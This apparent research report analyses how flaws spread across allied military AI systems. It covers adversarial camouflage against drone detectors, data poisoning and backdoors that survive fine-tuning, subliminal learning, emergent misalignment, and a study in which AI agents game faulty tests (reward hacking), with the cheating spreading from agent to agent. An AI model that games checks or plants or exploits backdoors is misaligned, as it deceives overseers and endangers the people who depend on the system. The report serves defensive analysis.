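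Katzir and Elovici showed in 2021 that an attacker can hardly ever tell in advance whether a particular input will fool a model it hasn't been tested on, as *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) points out. An enemy who sends a tank column forward relying on an untested pattern to fool the model is therefore taking a large risk, and has a strong incentive to get a copy of the real model.

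### What one captured model is worth

An attacker without a copy of a model can send it pictures and learn from its answers, but Arakelyan and colleagues say this usually takes between 1,000 and 100,000 queries for each altered picture. An enemy could not easily send that many queries to the model on an allied drone. It would not need to if it shot down the drone and recovered the model, and it might not need to if it downloaded the base model from which the allies built theirs.

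To measure how much access to a related model helps an attacker, Arakelyan and colleagues trained 352 image classifiers from 21 kinds of public base model, using four datasets and four adaptation methods. They then attacked each classifier using others adapted from the same base, which gave about 20,000 comparisons. Having the base model's weights helped about as much as knowing everything else about how the target was made. An attack that used only the base model beat a strong query-based method and often did nearly as well as an attack with full access to the target.

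This experiment is good evidence that weaknesses survive when a military adapts a public model, which Feldman and colleagues could only expect in 2019. But the base models were mostly small and old by today's standards, and the attacks changed pixels in digital images, which is easier than painting a vehicle to fool a model.

A single attack can also affect models that do different tasks. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) attacked widely used vision base models and disrupted captioning, image search, depth estimation and other tasks that relied on them. If one ally adapted a base model to identify vehicles and another adapted the same model to estimate their distance, one attack on the base model could affect both.

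If five allies adapt the same private base model, an enemy can take a copy from whichever of them guards it worst. The enemy may also be able to copy the model without stealing a file or capturing a drone. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and trains an imitation on its answers. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) warn NATO in *AI Model Extraction Attacks* that an adversary can use an extracted model to develop and test evasions offline, where the defenders can't observe the work. Their simulations showed that defences which monitor each user separately can miss copying by a coordinated group. A coalition network with thousands of users in many countries would therefore have to look for patterns across all its users.

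In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue more broadly against putting commercial base models in military systems. They say that these models open new routes of attack, that adversaries can replicate the models from their outputs, and that research has shown it is always possible to build attacks that transfer across all existing base models. The first two claims fit the evidence above. The third is too strong, because experiments that try to break a whole pool of models usually need several different attacks.

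### Counting the attacks needed to break a coalition

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues turned the number of attacks into a measure, which they call systemic adversarial robustness:

systemic adversarial robustness = smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of the pool ÷ number of models in the pool

Each attack is one altered version of the same original input, and a model counts as broken if at least one of the attacks fools it. A low value means a few attacks fool many models. The highest value is 1, which applies when every model needs its own attack or when no set of attacks can break the chosen share of models.

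Suppose an enemy has three paint patterns for a tank, and five allied models respond to them as follows.

| Pattern | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Fooled | Fooled | Fooled | Correct |
| 2 | Fooled | Fooled | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 3 | Correct | Correct | Fooled | Fooled | Fooled |

Pattern 1 alone breaks three of the five models, so systemic adversarial robustness is 1/5, or 0.2, if the enemy wants to break 60% of the pool. No single pattern breaks all five, but patterns 2 and 3 together do, so the value for the whole pool is 2/5, or 0.4. That value would be 1 if each model fell only to a pattern of its own. The usual test of individual robustness would not distinguish that pool from this one, because every model in both falls to at least one pattern.

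The enemy can exploit both patterns fully only if the allies watch separate sectors. If all five watch the same tank, it can carry only one pattern at a time, and at least two allies will still recognise it.

Finding the smallest set of attacks is impractical for a large pool, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead search for one input that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest. The result can be too high. In the example, a search that began with pattern 1 would still need both other patterns to break models A and E, giving 0.6 instead of 0.4.

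This error has a proven limit. If each search finds the best available input, the number of attacks is at most 1 + ln(n) times the true minimum, where n is the number of models to break. For five models, that is about 2.6 times. But real searches miss some inputs that would work, and the error this adds has no general limit. A fall in the measured number of attacks may therefore mean that the models' weaknesses overlap more, or only that the search method works better on the new models than on the old ones.

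### Pools of digit classifiers

The first experiments used small models that recognise handwritten digits, divided into three pools of 20. In the low-diversity pool, the models had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting values. The medium-diversity pool also varied the training data and methods, and the high-diversity pool varied the network design as well. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues had full access to every model and could change each pixel by only a small amount.

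The high-diversity pool needed substantially more attacks than the other two pools when changes were limited to 5% of the brightness range, and it kept this advantage when larger changes were allowed. This suggests that a coalition would get less protection from retraining one design on each ally's own pictures than from using different designs.

However, the high-diversity pool may have scored better partly because its models were individually harder to fool. Most of them were convolutional networks, a design well suited to images, while the other pools used a simpler design. The high-diversity models were also more accurate, averaging 99.2% against 98.0% and 98.3% in the other pools. If they were individually harder to fool, the pool would have scored better even if its models' weaknesses overlapped as much as those in the other pools.

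A second digit experiment comes closer to isolating the overlap. It used distillation, training one model on another's outputs. One teacher model labelled 240,000 images of digits, and all 20 models from the high-diversity pool trained on its labels. The number of attacks needed to break 85% of the models fell substantially, while the success rate against individual models hardly changed. An army that tested only its own model before and after such training would therefore have seen little change.

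### Pools of language models

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then tested language models with harmful requests that the models should refuse. Each attack added text to the request, and a model counted as broken if a separate classifier judged its answer harmful. One pool had eight models from five developers. The other had six models, five from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. The models in both pools were trained first on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and then on outputs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

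The table gives the average number of attacks over 100 requests. When the search could not break the required share of the pool, the request counted as needing one attack per model.

| Pool and goal | Before distillation | After the first teacher | After both teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, break all | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models, break half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Six models, break all | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
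| Six models, break half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

Even before distillation, fewer than eight attacks were enough to defeat all eight models, although the models came from five developers. Distillation from the first teacher cut that number by a quarter. The six models, which were more alike to begin with, hardly changed after distillation from the first teacher but lost almost half of their remaining robustness after the second. Neither teacher was consistently worse, and a buyer could not have predicted the effect from the teachers' names.

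Shared weaknesses may not explain all of the fall in these numbers. A model that answers a harmful request without any added text counts as already broken, so training that only weakened refusals would also reduce the number of attacks. A test on ten small models helps separate the two effects. During distillation from DeepSeek-R1, systemic adversarial robustness for breaking 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%, while average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. The systemic measure also dropped significantly after 5% of a pass through the training data, compared with about 15% for the individual measure.

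The two percentages are on different scales, so the gap between them does not measure how much of the damage came from overlap. Because the experiment compared the same pools before and after training, it also can't fully separate the effect of sharing a teacher from the effect of any further training. A pool whose members each learned from a different teacher would be a better comparison. Still, the digit and language experiments found effects in the same direction. Distillation can pass on traits other than weakness to attack, and it can link products from companies that have no contract with each other.

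Refusing harmful requests is also a different task from summarising an intercepted message or ranking targets, so the number of attacks needed may differ for a coalition's systems. The coalition could run the same test on its own models by counting how many altered messages it takes to make every ally's system omit the same fact.

### Patterns on vehicles, seen from above

Attacking a model with a painted vehicle is harder than with a digital image or a line of text, because the pattern has to still work after printing, at a distance, in glare and from a camera angle that the attacker doesn't choose.

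*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of adversarial patches both in digital images and outdoors. Inserted digitally into test images, the larger patches cut one detector's average precision, a standard score for finding objects, from 0.71 to 0.02. The researchers also fixed printed patches about 1.2 metres square to the roof of a Jeep in the California desert and filmed it from a drone, mostly from about 120 metres up. In the outdoor footage, they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended on any of the four versions of the detector they tried.

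They suspected that size was the main problem. Even in digital tests, shrinking the patch or the picture to 89.5% of its original size removed the effect in the example they examined. They had trained most of the patches without varying the scale, so a better-prepared attacker could have done more. They also used a single desktop graphics card, a small fraction of the computing power available to a hostile state.

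More recent patches do work outdoors when the attacker knows the model. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, filmed cars from a building about 40 metres high and from a drone at about 60 metres. On a side street, patches on the roof reduced the detector's confidence to between 20% and 34% of normal. In a car park the results varied more, from 21% in one shaded test to 75% in one sunlit test. Strips laid around the car had done best in simulation, but on the street they left confidence at 43% to 75% of normal, so an attacker who relied on the simulation would have chosen the weaker placement.

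Woo and Lee attacked one detector with full access to it. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera tested one decal on 11 models in a simulated city (*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, 2026). They designed the decal using two of the models, SegFormer-B0 and RetinaNet. They compared it with an ordinary decal of the same size, because anything on a roof can confuse a model a little. The table shows six of the models.

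| Model | Used to design the decal | Fooled by the decal | Fooled by an ordinary decal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | No | 77% | 17% |
| FCN-R50 | No | 19% | 1% |
| SegFormer-B0 | Yes | 13% | Under 1% |
| SegFormer-B2 | No | 2% | 0% |
| RetinaNet | Yes | 5% | 3% |
| FCOS | No | 5% | 5% |

The decal did far more damage to DeepLabv3 than to either of the models used to design it, though Shrestha and colleagues note that DeepLabv3 was also unusual in how many vehicles it located without a decal. The decal barely affected SegFormer-B2, a larger version of SegFormer-B0. Attacks transferred well between the related classifiers that Arakelyan and colleagues tested, but those classifiers started from the same trained weights, while the two SegFormer models share a design and have different weights. The brand or design of a neighbour's model is a poor guide to whether one pattern will fool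 both that model and an ally's own.

The models that responded strongly, including DeepLabv3, all perform segmentation, which means outlining vehicles pixel by pixel. The four detectors, which draw a box around each vehicle, responded hardly more than they did to an ordinary decal. Liu and colleagues also found that attacks weaken when they are transferred between tasks. Camouflage that they developed using two detectors cut a third detector's average precision from 81% to 17%, but reduced the accuracy of one segmentation model's outlines only from 84% to 80%. Two allies may therefore gain more protection by using models that perform different tasks on the same pictures than by buying rival detectors.

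The camera's position mattered as much. Against SegFormer-B0, the decal worked on 29% of vehicles seen from almost directly overhead, 4% at 40 to 50 degrees from the vertical, and none beyond 60 degrees. In near-overhead views, the success rate fell from 69% below 30 metres to 4% above 50 metres. Height matters because each pixel covers more ground from higher up, which blurs the pattern. A high-flying drone with a long lens could still resolve the pattern, so a sharper camera would help the attacker as well as the army using it.

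Shrestha and colleagues also printed the decal and photographed it on die-cast model cars. It failed in all 21 usable pairs of photographs. That is too few pairs to tell whether the decal works less well in reality than in simulation. The simulation had predicted a success rate of 12.1%, and even a decal that worked 13.3% of the time would fail 21 times in a row about 5% of the time.

### When the attacker has several different models

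Varied models may give a coalition less protection than the low transfer rates suggest, because an attack can be designed against several models at once. The best evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who used four dissimilar detectors together to design camouflage for the whole surface of a vehicle. In simulation, it fooled those four detectors 77% of the time. It fooled detectors outside the group about as often, at 82% for convolutional networks and 80% for transformers, the other main type of image model. On a 1:18 scale model car, the rates were between 66% and 73%. Camouflage that they designed on a single detector did poorly against very different ones.

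The number of detectors mattered less than how different they were. Camouflage designed on two closely related detectors transferred much worse than camouflage designed on two dissimilar ones. Adding a fifth detector brought little improvement.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) similarly reports that camouflage designed on two detectors reduced average precision by at least 47.1% on other detectors.

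A coalition that uses five different models has good protection against an enemy who has captured one of them. It has much less against an enemy who has captured three or four, who can use the differences between them to find a pattern that also fools the rest. An enemy could also use public detectors instead of captured models, if those detectors differ enough from each other and do a similar job to the military ones.

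Liu and colleagues tested at distances of 5 to 40 metres and covered the whole vehicle, which partly explains why they succeeded where roof patches failed. Those distances fit a small attack drone in its final approach better than a reconnaissance drone far overhead. They counted an attack as successful when the detector's confidence fell below 50%, but an army worried about missing tanks could set a lower alarm threshold.

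### From full access to a battlefield

In the experiments on pools of models, the researchers had access to every model, so they could search for inputs that broke many at once and see immediately which ones had failed. An enemy with one captured model would probably need more attacks, and could not check which allies each attack had fooled. The 3.82 attacks that broke eight language models are therefore closer to what a very well-informed enemy would need than to what a typical one would.

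Laboratory attackers can also tailor an input to one picture. Shrestha and colleagues measured how much this helps, using 24 overhead pictures. A printable decal designed separately for each picture fooled SegFormer-B0 every time, while a single decal designed to work on any vehicle from any height fooled it in 42% of them. A tank crew doesn't know where the drone will be, so it would need the second kind of decal.

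A test that scores single pictures doesn't account for the fact that a drone usually sees a vehicle more than once. If a pattern worked in 69% of frames and each frame were independent, it would hide the vehicle for ten frames in a row only about 2% of the time. The real figure would be higher because frames taken moments apart are far from independent, but a drone that circles a vehicle also sees it from angles at which the pattern may fail.

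All the vehicle tests described here used ordinary cameras. They do not measure how much less effective the attacks would be against infrared or radar sensors, on which a pattern designed for visible colours may have little effect.

Hartnett and colleagues raise the more basic objection that an attack matters only if the enemy has no easier way to get the same result. Someone who wants to defeat a stop-sign detector can cover the sign with a plastic sheet. An army can likewise hide a tank under netting, which needs no captured model and also works against human observers. The paint pattern would be worth the effort mainly for vehicles that have to move in the open. An army that had captured a drone could drive painted vehicles past it for weeks and correct the pattern after each failure, which none of these research teams had the means to do.

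## Experiments on flaws inherited from shared data or a parent model

Someone who can influence how a model is trained can create a new weakness in it, whereas an enemy who paints a tank to fool the model has to find a weakness it already has. Developers can also create weaknesses by accident. Such a flaw can reach several allies' models through shared training data, a shared base model, a model whose outputs they learn from, or the AI agents they work alongside. Researchers have tested all four routes in the laboratory, mostly on small language models. None of the experiments described here used a military system, so applying their results to a coalition is an inference.

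### A few hundred poisoned documents

In data poisoning, an attacker adds harmful examples to a model's training data, often to create a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase, appears in its input. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so they usually miss the backdoor.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which for a large model would be a huge amount. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which consisted of ordinary text followed by a trigger and gibberish. The larger models trained on more clean text, in some cases over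 20 times as much as the smallest.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing chat models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

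Allies could inherit the same flaw by sharing only a source of data. If five allies hired five developers who each collected text from the public web, the same few hundred poisoned documents could end up in all five models, and one trigger could then disable them all.

But a headquarters would quickly notice a model producing gibberish and could stop using it. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German on a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened this behavior.

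The poison also has to get past the developers' filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planting text in website comment sections. Their figures imply that about 4% of it would survive the usual extraction and filtering. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims. A plausible lie about an enemy vehicle might therefore get through more easily than a trigger that produces nonsense.

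### One partner's data in a common model

A model that recognizes enemy vehicles needs military pictures, which allies have to collect themselves. *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019), by researchers funded by the US Army Research Laboratory and the British Ministry of Defence, describes two ways for coalition partners to train a model together. Partners can send their training data to whichever of them has enough computing power, or each can train a model on its own data and send it to a server that fuses the models into one. Federated learning usually means the second method, in which the raw data stays with each partner.

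*A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2019) explains why coalition partners might share trained models rather than data. In its scenario, the United States, Britain and a fictional ally called Kish patrol neighbouring areas, so each sees things the others don't. A partner with very sharp images may not want to share them, because they would reveal how good its cameras are. Sharing a model trained on them lets the others benefit without seeing the images.

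The partners end up with one common model, so one partner's bad data can affect them all. Verma and colleagues recognise this danger and write that the coalition must protect itself against adversaries who introduce poor data. They also offer a rule for deciding whether to accept a partner's data. An ally gains if the combined data contains more correct examples than its own did:

combined examples × (1 − combined error rate) > own examples × (1 − own error rate)

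Counting the correct examples that shared data would add makes sense when the errors are honest mistakes, which are scattered, but it misses a small number of planted examples that all train a model to make the same error. Suppose an army has 10,000 labelled pictures, 2% of them wrong, and a partner offers another 5,000, 4% of them wrong. If none are duplicates, the army gains 4,800 correct pictures and should accept. Now suppose an enemy agent in the partner's labelling office has replaced 250 of the offered pictures with pictures of tanks that carry a certain marking, all labelled "lorry". The offer still adds more than 4,500 correct pictures, so an army that only counts correct examples would still accept it.

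Verma and colleagues also propose that partners score each contribution for quality (how close it is to the truth) and value (how much it changes the model's decisions). A contribution with a backdoor could score well on both, because most of it is accurate and the value score counts harmful and helpful changes equally.

Sharing models instead of data makes inspection even harder, because the other allies never see the pictures. Fusing several models might dilute one partner's backdoor until it stops working, but Souly and colleagues trained each model on all its data in one place, so their experiments can't show whether this happens. Barclay and colleagues suggest keeping records like those the food industry uses to trace a product back to a farm and find every other product made from the same batch. If allies discovered a bad batch of pictures, they could use such records to identify which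 models to withdraw, but the records would not help them discover the batch.

### Faults that outlast fine-tuning

Arakelyan and colleagues' attacks on adapted image classifiers suggest that when allies adapt the same base model, their own training will not remove its faults. The weaknesses these attacks exploited came from ordinary training, so they are also the best evidence here on accidental faults. In most other experiments, researchers plant a fault deliberately so that they know exactly what to look for after fine-tuning.

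In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a fault in models of three sizes by poisoning 0.1% of their pretraining text. They then trained the models on only clean data to make them agents that operate a computer. The fault made an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, it survived all three stages of clean training.

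How well the fault survived depended on the trigger. When the trigger was the kind of ordinary text that the victim's own computer would supply, the fault appeared on 92.7% of test prompts. When it was a rare string that the attacker had to insert, the fault appeared on 10.5%. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt if the fault appeared in any of 32 tries, so these figures overstate the risk in a single use. If the tries are independent, the average rate behind the 92.7% figure could be as low as 8% per try. But an attacker may need only one success and would get many tries at a busy headquarters.

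Three other experiments used different faults and different kinds of later training. *Malice in Agentland* and *MetaBackdoor* fine-tuned models that already had a backdoor. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus.

| Experiment | Planted fault | Later clean training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Runs the attacker's command | Three stages that produce an agent | 92.7% or 10.5% of prompts, depending on the trigger |
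| *Malice in Agentland* (2025) | Backdoor in an agent | Thousands of clean examples | Over 90% success on one test, 100% on another |
| *MetaBackdoor* (2026) | Reveals its private instructions | An unrelated task, sorting news articles | About 40% success |
| Graf and colleagues | Prefers one company | Training to follow instructions | About 40% of the effect in the smallest model, under 15% in larger ones |

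The high figures for *Malice in Agentland* come from models in which 25% or 50% of the earlier fine-tuning data was poisoned, far more than an outsider could normally arrange. In Hu and colleagues' tests with ordinary text as the trigger, the fault survived better in larger models, from 13.1% of prompts in the smallest to 92.7% in the largest, but the preference planted by Graf and colleagues faded more in larger models. This may be because clean training doesn't trigger a backdoor and so doesn't correct it, whereas a general preference can show up in everyday answers, where training can correct it. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

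Acceptance tests would probably miss a surviving backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. In *MetaBackdoor*, the compromised model sorted news correctly 91.55% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 91.68% for a clean one. Five armies could each test the same compromised base model, find nothing wrong, and be reassured that their results matched.

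A backdoor that only partly survives fine-tuning could still be serious for a coalition. Suppose five allies each fine-tune the same compromised model, and each copy responds to the trigger 40% of the time. If the copies respond independently, all five fail together only 1% of the time, but at least one fails 92% of the time. If each responds 90% of the time, all five fail 59% of the time. Fine-tuning that weakens a backdoor can therefore protect the coalition from losing every system at once while doing little against an enemy who needs only one system to fail.

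### Traits passed through innocent-looking data

Allies may also use a strong model to write or label the training data for smaller ones. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained on text from another model can pick up that model's traits, even when the text has nothing to do with them. They called this effect subliminal learning.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. A student model, copied from the same base model, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction. Afterwards, it often names the owl as its favourite animal. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that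 Cloud and colleagues also found that students inherited misalignment, meaning aims or habits that a model's developers did not intend, from a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or written reasoning.

Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student had to share a base model for the trait to transfer. Their mathematical explanation is that two copies of one model start with the same parameters, so training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs tends to move its parameters in the direction the teacher's moved, and the student picks up the unrelated trait as well. The same training would not be expected to produce that trait in a model with different starting parameters.

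If this condition held strictly, an ally could avoid inheriting a teacher's misalignment by choosing a base model unrelated to the teacher's. Five allies that trained on the outputs of one misaligned teacher might all inherit its misalignment if they had adapted the same base model the teacher was built from. Choosing an unrelated base model would help much more than changing suppliers did in the experiments on accidental errors.

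Later experiments support a looser version of the condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between a Qwen model and an OLMo model, in either direction. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer between different models, but it was usually tiny. They worked mainly with models of only 160 million parameters and compared each student with controls whose teachers had no special preference. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students beat every control, with a typical gain of 35.3 percentage points among those that did. When the two differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their training text, 19% beat every control, with a typical gain of 0.8 points. The largest gain in that group was 61.1 points, so a different starting point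 makes strong transfer unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

Traits can also pass between model families when the teacher writes ordinary answers instead of numbers. Feng and colleagues think this happens because the text contains faint traces of the trait, which human readers and other models can often detect. A ministry could check training text for these traces, but a list of numbers would contain none that it could read.

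Researchers have also disputed whether subliminal learning matters outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it is a fragile side effect of LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing power by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all of the parameters. Feng and colleagues agree that it is strongest with small add-ons. With one set of about 26,000 number lists, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully trained student. But they found that full training also passes on traits if the student sees enough different examples, and Tang and colleagues observed transfer under full training in their small models. An army with little computing power would have good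 reason to use LoRA, which is more likely than full training to pass traits on.

Nief and colleagues also found that the trait tends to appear only when the student runs under the same standing instructions as in training. One student named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers under its training instructions, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed them. An army might therefore suppress an inherited trait by changing the instructions. It might also miss the trait by testing a model under one set of instructions and then deploying it under another that brings the trait out.

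Most of this research measures preferences for particular animals, which are easy to count but very different from a military failure. Askin and colleagues tested misalignment in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Student models acquired it from harmless prompts, even when they wrote all the training text themselves and the teacher only scored it. Training on aligned data, or with an aligned teacher, mostly reversed the misalignment. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal transfer in eight new tasks. One was summarising, which military staffs also use AI for. In that task, a preference for whales passed on almost every time, but one for giraffes never did. The paper also presents a method that identified and prevented the transfer without harming the student's performance. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) extends the effect from language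 models to transfer between different kinds of data, which could matter for systems that analyse images.

A common teacher can pass on vulnerabilities as well as misalignment. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that distilling pools of models from one teacher made them easier to attack together.

### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

A teacher or base model can become misaligned without anyone intending it. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

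In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI. They got the same effect by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance. They also found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress it in a model trained on insecure code.

Armies will want models that do things most developers train them to avoid, such as planning deceptions or discussing weapons. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, imagine a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse fewer requests and accidentally gets one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. Their experiments make this look avoidable. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It appeared late in training, after the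 models had mostly learned the task. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill.

The best-known figure, Betley and colleagues' rate of 20%, also exaggerates how common the bad answers were. Schreiber and Goldstein note that it came from eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that rates also change with the judge and the scoring threshold. They tested eight open models on 13 sets of harmful training data and found that two models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways.

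Random variation between training runs affects how likely allies are to fail together. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, three models became misaligned in one training run but not in another that differed only in its random seed. Two allies that fine-tuned the same base model on the same narrow data might therefore get different results. If one ally fine-tuned the model and gave the finished version to the others, any misalignment from that training run would be in every ally's copy.

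### Cheating that spreads between running agents

A flaw can also spread after deployment, without changing any model's parameters. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. An agent could pass it only by cheating, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions forbade cheating. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

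Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read a record of each other's earlier submissions. When the record contained a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours, and no work was labelled "accepted". Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest work. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of the remaining agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. That comparison can't prove on its own that the neighbours caused the cheating, since agents also cheated more after seeing honest colleagues fail. But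 in the team experiments, Vaid controlled what each agent saw, and seeing a cheat clearly increased cheating.

Warnings helped if they came early. In networks where the planted honest agents warned the others about the faulty test, cheating stayed at 12%. In teams, a warning cut it to 20% if the cheat had not yet been labelled in the record, but 82% of agents still cheated if it was already recorded as accepted. Rejecting cheats did not always stop agents from copying them either. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record copied them.

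A coalition could face a similar problem if allied planning agents shared a workspace. Suppose a rule requires two independent sources for every target, but an automatic check only counts the entries. One ally's agent lists the same source twice, and the check accepts it. If other allies' agents read that report and learned to do the same, the coalition would produce a growing number of targets that appeared to have two sources but had only one.

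Cheating could spread between allies even if they ran different models. Vaid found that a record of an accepted cheat also raised cheating in the other OpenAI models and in two small open ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record showed an accepted cheat. A mixture of models might therefore slow the spread, but the experiment did not test this because every network ran a single model. Choosing a particular company's models is not a reliable safeguard either. Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

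The effect also depended heavily on the problem. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, whereas military planning rarely has a check so simple that an agent can see exactly how to pass it.

The table separates coalition training from other data poisoning, and narrow training from subliminal learning, because each requires the allies to share something different. Its last column covers the experiments and proposals described in this section.

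| Route | What the allies must share | Strength of evidence | Tested on a defence system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned public data | Sources of training text | Strong for planting a simple trigger, weaker for its survival in a finished product | No |
| Poisoned coalition data | A jointly trained model | Indirect, from poisoning experiments on single models | No |
| Flawed base model | The base model | Good that some planted faults survive fine-tuning, mixed on how often | No |
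| Subliminal learning from a misaligned teacher | The teacher's outputs and usually the base model | Many replications for simple preferences, fewer for misalignment | No |
| Narrow training | The finished model, or a base model and similar training data | Replicated, but inconsistent between models and training runs | No |
| Contact between agents | A workspace in which agents see each other's work | One large study of programming tasks, with other recent studies also reporting spread | No |

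## Cases in which a shared system failed or was withdrawn

Past failures show how fast problems spread through a shared system, what stops them and how long recovery takes. This section covers a faulty security update, an air-defence missile system, a fighter jet engine part, and government decisions that cut users off from AI models. None involved an AI model misleading several allied forces at once, so each is relevant to only part of the risk. In several cases, the decision to stop using a shared system affected far more users than the original fault.

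### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Falcon, a security program from the American company CrowdStrike, monitors computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released a routine update for Windows machines, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024). More than 8 million Windows machines crashed and kept crashing each time they restarted, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

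Falcon compares activity on a computer with patterns of suspicious behaviour, which CrowdStrike sends out as data files. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the underlying fault to February 2024, when the company introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first, because the early patterns accepted anything in the 21st field and Falcon never tried to read the missing value. A pattern in the July update required something specific in that field. Falcon tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, and the error crashed the whole computer because Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

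The company's tests missed the mismatch because the test patterns also accepted anything in the 21st field. An automatic validator checked the July patterns before release, but it relied on the same definition that wrongly specified 21 values. Allies could repeat this mistake by testing a shared model on pictures from the same pool as its training data. If a new enemy vehicle is mislabeled in that pool, a model that has learned the wrong label will pass the test.

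CrowdStrike's update contained data and, the company says, was separate from Falcon's AI models. Each new version of the program goes through Microsoft's certification tests, but these can only cover the data files that exist at the time. Military AI also takes in new data between versions, such as lists of vehicle types, alarm thresholds and standing instructions. An army that carefully approved every new model but accepted such changes automatically would have the same gap.

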